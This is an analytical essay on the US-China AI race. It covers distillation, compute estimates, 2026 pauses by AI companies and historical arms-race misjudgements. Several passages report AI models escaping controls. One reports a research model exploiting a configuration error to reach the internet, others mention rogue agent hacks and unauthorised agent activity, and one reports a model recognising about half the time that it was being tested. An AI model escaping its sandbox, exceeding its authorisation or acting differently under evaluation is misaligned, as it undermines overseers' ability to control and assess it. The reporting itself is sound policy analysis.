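The best-known method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another:

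1. An American laboratory spends a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and learns from the attempts that succeed.
2. After the model's release, a Chinese developer sends it huge numbers of chosen questions, often through resellers that hide who is asking.
3. The developer trains its own model to imitate the answers. This takes far less compute than learning the same skills by trial and error.
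4. If the answers are computer code, the developer can run them, keep the ones that work, and add some reinforcement learning of its own.

Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that several Chinese laboratories had together used 24,000 accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these exchanges, according to ChinaTalk. The scale has since grown, and Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

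The same article gives an example of how well distillation can work. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 answers from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But improving a small model is easier than bringing a large one close to the frontier, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much of China's overall progress comes from copying.

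Distillation is only part of fast-following, which ChinaTalk compares to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. A follower can wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less, or read about a method that an American laboratory has already shown to work. Even knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about the system was public.

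The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI abilities have grown with compute, that should put America about 13 months ahead. IFP uses evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments to estimate that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that lead. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch measures.

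A broader IFP report on automated AI research, from August 2026, uses somewhat different figures. It says that America has ten times China's compute and a lead of about eight months, and that countering distillation could add about seven more months, a figure it attributes to an American industry estimate. American AI companies want government help against distillation, so they have a reason to favour a high figure. Nobody has measured the effect directly, so six or seven months is best treated as an informed guess.

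American companies have recently made copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says its measures against copying have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. ChinaTalk notes that developers who use a model for programming, which is the skill most useful for building better AI, can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes.

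### If America limits research compute

ChinaTalk considers two ways to slow American AI. One is to restrict what companies use for research, for example by capping compute. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. A laboratory that loses half of its compute therefore loses much less than half of its progress.

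Suppose each doubling of American research compute adds the same number of months to the American lead, and Chinese compute stays the same. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds 13/4 = 3.25 months, so halving American research compute would shorten the lead by 3.25 months.

The table compares this with two other estimates. The middle row uses IFP's August figures and adds the eight-month lead and the seven months lost to distillation. The last row uses Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb that ten times the compute is worth one to two years.

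| American compute advantage | Lead if China could not copy | Lead lost by halving research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 3.3 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 4.5 months |
| 10 times | 12 to 24 months | 3.6 to 7.2 months |

On the first row's figures, halving the compute reduces the lead America would have without copying from 13 months to about 10. China would then be just over three months behind if distillation still recovered 6.5 months, or nearly five months behind if it recovered half of the 10-month lead. America would probably stay ahead, but a three-month lead is small, and it would disappear at the upper end of the last row.

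The calculation treats the loss as happening only once. Laboratories also use compute to discover better methods, so a lasting cap could add to the loss each year.

### Forethought's case that America can afford it

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its compute rather than a research lead of a few months. He estimates that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China. IFP's ratio of 16 differs mainly because it compares the countries' leading laboratories rather than their total compute. The two figures could both be right if the leading American laboratories control a larger share of their country's compute than the leading Chinese ones do. People sometimes mix up the two comparisons. For instance, *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours,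 uses 16 for the countries as a whole.

Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, he thinks this advantage makes the American laboratory's research only about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, halving the American laboratory's compute would slow its research by about 30 per cent. If China kept up its present pace, it would then gain about 3.6 months a year and catch up in roughly two years.

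But China would have trouble keeping up that pace. Even with half its compute, the American laboratory would do research about a third faster than its Chinese counterpart could alone. As China caught up, it would have less to copy and would depend more on its own, slower research. China could therefore come very close to the United States without passing it, as long as the United States still had more compute for research.

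Parrack also argues that America would be stronger even if the two countries' models were equally good. Suppose America has nine units of compute to China's one, and each country puts half a unit into research. America then has 8.5 units left for using AI and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. He compares this to having many more AI workers in the economy and the armed forces, including several defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

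That advantage is useful only if America uses the compute where it matters. Private companies own most of it, and having more AI workers would not help an army that was slow to adopt them. Still, Parrack's argument is a good reason to limit AI research rather than AI use, since limiting use would give up the advantage he thinks is most durable.

### If America delays releases

ChinaTalk's other scenario is delayed release, which would also make Chinese developers wait longer for new models to learn from.

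Suppose America is seven months ahead of China and starts delaying the release of every model by six months, and this sets China back by d months. America's best public model is then 1 + d months ahead of China, and its best unreleased model is 7 + d months ahead. If China depends so heavily on new American models that it loses the full six months, the public model's lead stays at seven months and the unreleased model's lead grows to 13. If China loses only three months, the public model's lead shrinks to four months and the unreleased model's lead grows to ten.

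Even someone who wants to preserve America's military lead might therefore favour slower releases. Elbaum, who worries that distillation is eroding that lead, recommends giving the Pentagon exclusive access to breakthrough models for a period before the public gets them.

Delaying releases and improving defences against copying partly substitute for each other. If American companies have already stopped most distillation, a delay interrupts less of it, so d is smaller. ChinaTalk doubts that all the revenue American companies lost to a delay would go to Chinese competitors. But delaying releases does little to reduce the danger from models that companies use internally.

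### How China could still catch up

China might get more compute. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, Chinese companies rent abroad about a fifth of their compute and a third of the compute they can use to train the most advanced models. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports an IFP estimate that smuggled chips make up another fifth of China's supply.

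An American rule of 16 November now requires a licence for data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster of advanced chips. If the rule removed all the rented compute that China can use for frontier training, it would set China back by about two months, assuming that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months. On the same assumption, America would lose 3.25 months by halving its own research compute. But the rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it strictly. Even so, Tencent's president has said that training of the company's models will slow down.

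China could also pool its compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls hurt a whole AI industry more than any single training run. On Parrack's figures, four equal Chinese laboratories would together have slightly more compute than one leading American laboratory. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says that China could catch up or take the lead if it concentrated its compute better than America did. So an American lead in total compute doesn't guarantee that an American company will stay ahead, especially if a cap applies to each company separately.

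China could catch up more quickly by stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model itself. According to both IFP's August report and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies cannot yet keep weights from a determined government. Racing does not prevent this kind of theft, and Parrack argues that a slower pace would help by giving laboratories time to improve their security. China would still need many chips to run a stolen model at scale.

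Chinese laboratories are also inventive, and DeepSeek became famous for getting strong results from few chips. Better methods would let China do more with its compute, but its leading laboratories publish their best models, so Americans can study the methods too. Laboratories with more compute can also run more experiments to find new methods. Efficiency explains part of why the gap is small, but on its own it gives little reason to expect China to improve faster than America.

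China may be stronger at using AI. Brookings describes a Chinese strategy of spreading AI through manufacturing, health care and government rather than pursuing AGI, and JPMorganChase sees China as betting that wide adoption will matter more than having the best models. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of months matters little in war because armed forces take years to adopt AI. If these views are right, the United States could fall behind in using AI even without slowing research, and delaying research by a few months would matter less than people fear.

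### If AI speeds up its own development

A small lead could become decisive if AI greatly accelerates AI research. Suppose models above some level make research ten times as fast, and America reaches that level six months before China. If America uses them at full speed, it will make five years of ordinary progress before China gets there. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* suggests one way such a lead might become decisive, through AI so good at hacking that an opponent with weaker AI could neither defend itself nor retaliate.

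If America limited itself to ordinary speed at that point, and China reached the same level six months later and sped up tenfold, China would close the gap in about three weeks and then overtake. China has less compute, so it would probably speed up by less, but even at twice the ordinary speed it would catch up in six months. Distillation could help it reach that level sooner. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that the benefits of distillation compound once AI starts to speed up research, because a developer who copies a stronger model also gets a better research assistant.

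This is the most serious version of the objection, because the limit would apply just when Amodei most wants one. The calculations for halving compute don't cover this case, since they assume that past trends continue. The evidence of acceleration is mixed so far. According to IFP's August report, Anthropic's own tests suggested faster progress with its Mythos models, while Epoch's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. If progress does accelerate sharply, the United States could safely slow down alone only briefly, and a longer slowdown would require China to limit its research too.

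### A lead that never feels large enough

Even if the figures support a slowdown, politicians may not be convinced. Qian thinks American worry about China has become largely psychological. She describes six beliefs about China's strengths in talent, electricity, data, commercial success, open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. Someone who learns that Chinese models are months behind can still base their worry on another of these beliefs.

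Qian argues that several of these strengths would help China little if the United States slowed down. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and more power can't make up for a lack of chips. Famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Raw data from Chinese apps also helps only to a limited extent, because recent progress depends increasingly on specialised training data, which Chinese laboratories still buy.

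She is persuasive about how officials use such facts, because nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. But wanting a larger lead can be rational. Someone who expects AI research to accelerate suddenly has good reason to think six months is too little, regardless of China's electricity supply.

A government could guard against endless postponement by deciding, before it slows down, how to measure its lead and how small that lead can get before it speeds up again. The comparison would have to include unreleased American models. Otherwise, a delay in releasing them could make China appear to catch up even while the real gap was growing.

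## What happened when AI companies held back

If competition between companies makes restraint infeasible, we should expect AI companies to abandon their promises to hold back, and none to slow its own work while rivals are close behind. In 2026 Anthropic did drop such a promise, but it and OpenAI also stopped some of their most advanced work, usually for a few weeks.

### Promises that gave way

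In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. That version required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

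Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and attributes this to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

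Anthropic publicly favours slower development, but it has adopted as policy the argument that competition between companies makes restraint infeasible. Yet it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It dropped its promise to pause because it expected competition to make pausing alone harmful, not because it had paused and fallen behind.

Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both apply to AI that could fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one:

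- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".
- **Every competitor with such a model is careful.** It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to keep going is greatest. The policy also doesn't define a significant lead in months, so Anthropic would have to judge for itself when the first promise had lapsed.

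People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the copy of the post on the LessWrong forum replied that the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy was "massive".

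The commenter has the stronger argument. A company has to publicly rewrite an unconditional promise to escape it, but a conditional promise may not apply in the first place. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) similarly allows OpenAI to relax its requirements "if another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even then, it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

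Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." The paraphrase leaves out the clause's conditions, although OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

Both texts are good evidence that competition makes companies reluctant to promise unilateral restraint. They are weaker evidence of how companies behave, because both companies had slowed some of their work within months of Anthropic's change.

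### What stopped and what continued

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Work on its Astra model that fell short of stricter security rules | Astra work that met them | Ready for release by 1 September | Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training and tests | Two weeks | Better security and monitoring |
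| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and tests | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Some training of unreleased models | Other training | Several weeks | Two incidents involving its models |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Work on less capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
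| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Existing products | Open-ended | Its researchers' safety concerns |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Existing products | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new model to improve later ones | Research with older models | 14 days per model | Slower recursive self-improvement |

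The first of these steps followed from a written rule in OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model with a "critical" capability. The company could not rule out that Astra had such a capability, so it slowed the model's development and told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI tightened its requirements even though the clause about careless rivals might have tempted it to relax them at the time.

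OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20 per cent as much compute as running it. By 1 September 2026, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had restarted its largest run but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

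OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By the company's count, the pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

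Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company postponed the start of pretraining from November. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text before developers refine it. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety and security work.

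These delays are all short. OpenAI's two pauses of training total 25 days. Six weeks is about a fifth of America's estimated seven-month lead over China, and Anthropic can keep doing other research while it waits. Its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei wants the law to require.

According to Mathur, Amodei nevertheless called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI, a six-week delay could erase most of that lead.

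### Whether rivals followed

On 14 August Anthropic said that a pause would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its new report. Four days later OpenAI announced that it had paused (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 31 August Anthropic disclosed its own pause.

Anthropic's pause had lasted several weeks and may have begun before OpenAI's announcement, so Anthropic may not have been copying OpenAI. Both companies were also responding to incidents that came to light in July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry credited the open letter on pacing, which appeared at about the same time. Because these possible causes came within a few weeks of one another, nobody can tell from the dates which one mattered.

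Embedded evaluators are a clearer case of imitation. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, and Altman said OpenAI intended to have them too, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). But evaluators do not slow a company down by themselves, so they were much easier to copy than a pause.

Amodei calls his explanation of why rivals might copy responsible behaviour the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect, and that this works best when the leading company sets the example.

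Competition for staff could plausibly reward restraint, though the evidence is anecdotal. Several people responsible for safety or ethics had left OpenAI before its August announcement. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wants other companies to match its latest delay. It is too early to say whether any will.

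### What it cost them

Google released Gemini 4 models in October and November, soon after OpenAI paused training for 11 days in September and decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. This is consistent with the objection, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's restraint helped Google. Google had probably done most of the training before OpenAI paused, and might have released the models on the same dates anyway. Shelving Astra is more likely to have helped a competitor than the pause, since customers could otherwise have bought Astra in October.

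On 19 November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By then it had disclosed its August pause, and its chief executive had publicly called for the industry to slow down. This is reasonable evidence that a company can pause and call for a slowdown and still attract enormous amounts of money. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would have raised more if it had done neither, or how investors reacted to its six-week delay, which it announced 11 days after the offering.

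Revenue and user numbers also would not show whether pausing hurt the companies. Customers pay for models already on the market, and both companies kept selling those and releasing others. If a pause in training loses a company customers, it would probably do so months later, when its next model is late or weaker than a rival's. By then, changes to the company's prices and products and delays at its rivals would also have affected its sales.

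Holding back appears to have hurt companies little so far, but that may change. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, and Rodriguez warns that a pause could hurt a company far more once AI does all the research.

Even if a pause does a company little harm, it may not achieve much. In Gan's model, a laboratory that holds back alone, even for years, reduces the danger far less than a shared rule would.

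### Why they held back

The timing suggests that security failures forced some of the pauses. OpenAI's pauses in August and September and Anthropic's in August all came after models had exceeded what their developers had authorised. Continuing would have risked another incident, so the companies had to stop and repair their systems. Such pauses show that a company will stop after an incident, which is easier than stopping to prevent one. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the August pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

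Anthropic's November delay is the best example of a company holding back. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. But according to Mathur, the company's staff had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, so it did have specific weaknesses to work on.

Outside pressure probably mattered too. Both companies were going through a voluntary federal review of their models, and Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Having to send these notices gave it legal as well as moral reasons to show that it was being careful.

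The commercial explanation is that caution had become good publicity. Nolan describes two companies preparing for trillion-dollar share offerings and competing to look more concerned about safety, while trying not to slow down enough to lose customers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, also suspects that the leading laboratories want rules that protect their position.

Gomez's suspicion explains the companies' calls for regulation more plausibly than it explains their pauses. A rule that applies to every company might protect the leader, but a leader that pauses alone gives its competitors a chance to catch up. Publicity could still have motivated a short pause if the companies expected to lose little by it.

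OpenAI kept its largest run on hold after the two-week pause, and Anthropic moved senior people away from building more capable models. These steps are hard to explain as publicity alone, because they use up resources that a company would rather spend on competing. However, outsiders have to rely on the companies' own accounts of them.

OpenAI was willing to delay Astra while it improved its safeguards, but it released the model in September without waiting until independent testers were satisfied. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient, and in its own tests Astra was its most aligned model so far. But according to Rodriguez, outside testers told the company that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested.

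The same problem affects the decision to end a pause. METR and Redwood Research, which assess AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but by late October METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than improvised decisions by each company.

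The companies slowed down with rivals close behind, whether out of fear or embarrassment, so their motives matter little to whether competition makes restraint impossible. Their motives matter more for how long restraint might last. A company that pauses to repair a fault has no reason to wait once the repair is done, and one that holds back for good publicity will resume when the publicity is no longer worth the delay.

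### What the companies may agree between themselves

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to AP. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

Amodei sees the accord as support for something like his embedded evaluators. The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so a signatory could comply fully while racing as hard as before. Its auditors could still help check compliance with a later agreement to slow down.

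Competition law may hinder such an agreement. InfoCom reports that lawyers have warned that coordination between the large laboratories could count as restricting output, which would break American competition rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thinks the exemption Amodei wants is unnecessary, and said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks.

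Amodei and Lehane may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Lehane gave no details of the framework, but if the companies are only comparing tests or security methods, they are not limiting what any of them produces. An agreement by all three to postpone their next models by six weeks would be much closer to what the lawyers warned about. Good intentions might not protect the companies, because competitors who agree to sell less can usually give a public-spirited reason for it.

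Unilateral restraint therefore faces the fewest legal obstacles, but it is also the kind that companies are least willing to promise. Anthropic did not need permission to delay its own model. It can also announce the delay and hope that others follow, since competition law mainly covers agreements, not companies independently making the same choice. But a company that will hold back only if its rivals do wants some assurance from them first, and giving that assurance may create the legal risk. When Anthropic called for a coordinated pacing mechanism in August, it specified that the mechanism should be "lawful".

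If Congress limited how fast companies could develop AI, that would largely avoid the problem, because companies would not need a private agreement. InfoCom reports that OpenAI supports two legislative efforts. The FRONTIER Act would make laboratories submit new models to independent evaluators. The other proposal, which senators from both parties were still drafting in September, would let the commerce secretary subject models to safety tests before release. Testing could delay a dangerous model, but as InfoCom describes them, neither proposal would directly limit how fast companies build new models.

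## How well states judge whether a rival is racing

The objection to restraint usually assumes that the rival is already racing. Americans believed this about Nazi Germany in the early 1940s, and the belief was reasonable at first but went out of date. They also believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was racing ahead in missiles, but this was wrong from the start.

### The German atomic bomb

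German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the physicist Leo Szilard, urging President Roosevelt to support atomic research. Both men feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. So did many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran its Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on America the following year. He had seen no intelligence about German progress and assumed that the Germans knew as much as he did.

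By then Germany had largely given up. In December 1941, with German troops stalled outside Moscow, an army official told research institutes that work on uranium was justified only if it was certain to be useful soon. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) reports that the army then cut the project's funding and handed it back to a civilian research council. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* explains that German scientists had advised that a bomb was possible in principle but would be very expensive and could not be ready soon.

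In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, gave the armaments minister, Albert Speer, a similar answer. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats this meeting as decisive, while *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* says it only confirmed the earlier decision. Speer turned to the V-2 rocket instead. America formally began the Manhattan Project that August, just after Germany had decided not to build a bomb.

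Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that a German bomb programme "was never started". They put the budget for German nuclear research at about 10 million marks, half a per cent of what the V-2 cost. But they think Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by mid-1940. The chance was small, but Einstein and Szilard had good reason to worry about it.

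British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that Germany was making no real progress toward an atomic bomb. It may have known earlier. One historian claims that Paul Rosbaud, a British spy in Germany, reported the German decision to give up on a bomb, but *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* says there is little evidence for this.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1944 that America could not treat the British conclusion as final while any real doubt remained. Spies can fail to find a secret programme because it does not exist or because they have looked in the wrong place. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed Allied troops into Europe, concluded from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The mission confirmed this in the spring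 of 1945.

### Why the Manhattan Project continued

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. According to Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he had doubted for some time that the work was still necessary, but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Security officers presented a file accusing him of spying. He showed that much of it was invented, but their chief still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

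*Rotblat Account* describes why other scientists stayed on the Manhattan Project. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most had no moral doubts. He also remembered Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, although at least one historian has questioned Rotblat's memory.

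*Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) reports that Einstein said after the war that he would not have lifted a finger if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb. But by 1944 the Manhattan Project no longer depended on the fear of a German bomb that had started it. It had a huge workforce, a nearly finished weapon and another enemy, Japan, to use it on. The same could happen with AI. If Americans learned that China was not racing, their AI companies would still have to repay investors and compete with one another.

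### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, before America did either. That November the Gaither Report, written by an official panel, warned of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. A surprise attack with that many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the country unable to retaliate.

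Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on this danger at RAND. He and another young colleague stayed out of its generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

In 1961 American analysts with satellite photographs found four Soviet missiles, all at one site, while America had about forty. These figures come from Ellsberg's memoir, as quoted in Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), rather than directly from the intelligence estimate. Ellsberg realised that the Soviets could have built many more since their first test but had chosen not to. They had passed up their only chance to be able to disarm America with missiles, which undermined his belief that they were bent on world conquest.

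The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". Secrecy then made the mistake harder to correct. The American army and navy had doubted the missile gap, but officials sidelined them, and the government classified the 1961 estimate above top secret. America did not slow its missile programme after the estimate.

Belfield thinks the scare brought forward the build-up of intercontinental missiles by about five years. This is a guess, and probably an overestimate, since the Soviets had tested such a missile first and America would have wanted its own anyway. He makes a stronger case that the scare led America to build missiles faster and in greater numbers than it needed to deter an attack.

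Soviet leaders made a similar mistake about America. Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviets assumed America would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and secretly built the largest programme in history. AEI uses this episode to argue against trusting agreements. If Belfield is right that the Soviets built their programme because of this assumption, the episode is also a reason for letting each side check on the other.

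### The Soviet bomb of 1949

Americans have also underestimated a rival. They expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Belfield attributes this speed to spying on the Manhattan Project. A forecast based only on the Soviets' own research would have missed how much they could copy, and forecasts of Chinese AI could be wrong for the same reason.

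The theft also complicates the argument that America was right to race. America built the bomb partly to keep Hitler from getting one first, but the designs it produced helped Stalin get one sooner.

Belfield acknowledges that he chose his two main cases as warnings, and that they cannot show whether governments overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them. He suspects that overestimates are more common, partly because armed forces and weapons makers get more money when the threat looks large. One reader objected that the atomic scientists were right to act on what they knew, because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible. Belfield largely agrees about 1939 to 1942, but he argues that better intelligence was valuable and criticizes how little it changed when it came.

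### Which mistake costs more

Grace's assurance game shows why a government might reasonably prefer one mistake about its rival to the other. The table shows how much a player loses by misjudging what its rival will do, if building has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Cost of building when the rival would have held back | Cost of holding back when the rival builds |
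|---|---|---|
| 10 units, the same as losing to the rival | 1 | 4 |
| 100 units | 46 | 4 |

In the first row, a player loses four times as much by mistakenly holding back as by mistakenly building. In the second row, it loses more than eleven times as much by mistakenly building as by mistakenly holding back, so it needs much less confidence in its rival before holding back.

Groves reasoned as if he were in the first row. If Germany had no bomb, building one would waste some money, but if Germany did have one, not building might lose America the war. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone is closer to the second row, and should worry much more about starting a race on false information. The table leaves out the danger that building can provoke a rival who would otherwise have held back.

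### Whether China is racing

Belfield worries that people who care about AI safety will one day support an American sprint to advanced AI because they wrongly think China has begun one. He defines a sprint as a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak. The same share of GDP was about $84 billion a year when he wrote in 2022. He suggests first checking whether top Chinese researchers have stopped publishing, where China's computing power is and how it is used, and what the government spends.

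Microsoft alone spent nearly that much on AI in 2025. By Belfield's measure, America is already sprinting, with private money, so its decision is more like the one it faced in 1944, whether to continue, than the one in 1939, whether to start.

The evidence about China is mixed:

- **Official plans.** The strategy that Brookings describes puts the wide use of AI ahead of AGI.
- **Companies' aims.** Alibaba's roadmap shows that at least one large company says it wants to build superintelligence.
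- **Spending.** Alibaba's planned investment averages about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of Microsoft's spending. It is only one company, however, and does not show what China spends as a whole.
- **Secrecy.** Leading Chinese laboratories still publish their best models, which is not what Belfield would expect during a secret sprint. But smuggled chips are hard to track.
- **Regulation.** China has rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive law, according to the Free Press Journal. The government is clearly willing to restrict AI companies, but rules on these subjects need not slow research.

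Chinese companies build AI models that are only months behind the American frontier, whereas wartime Germany never achieved even a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. It is unclear whether China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first, and whether it would keep going if America slowed down.

Intelligence agencies may find these questions harder to answer than the one about Soviet missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI systems the way analysts count missiles or aircraft. AI capabilities are also easy to exaggerate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites a warning from the AI researcher Missy Cummings that a country could fake an advance and lead its rivals to pursue something that may be impossible. Khrushchev did much the same when he claimed that the Soviet Union was producing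 missiles like sausages.

### How much of the race is rhetoric

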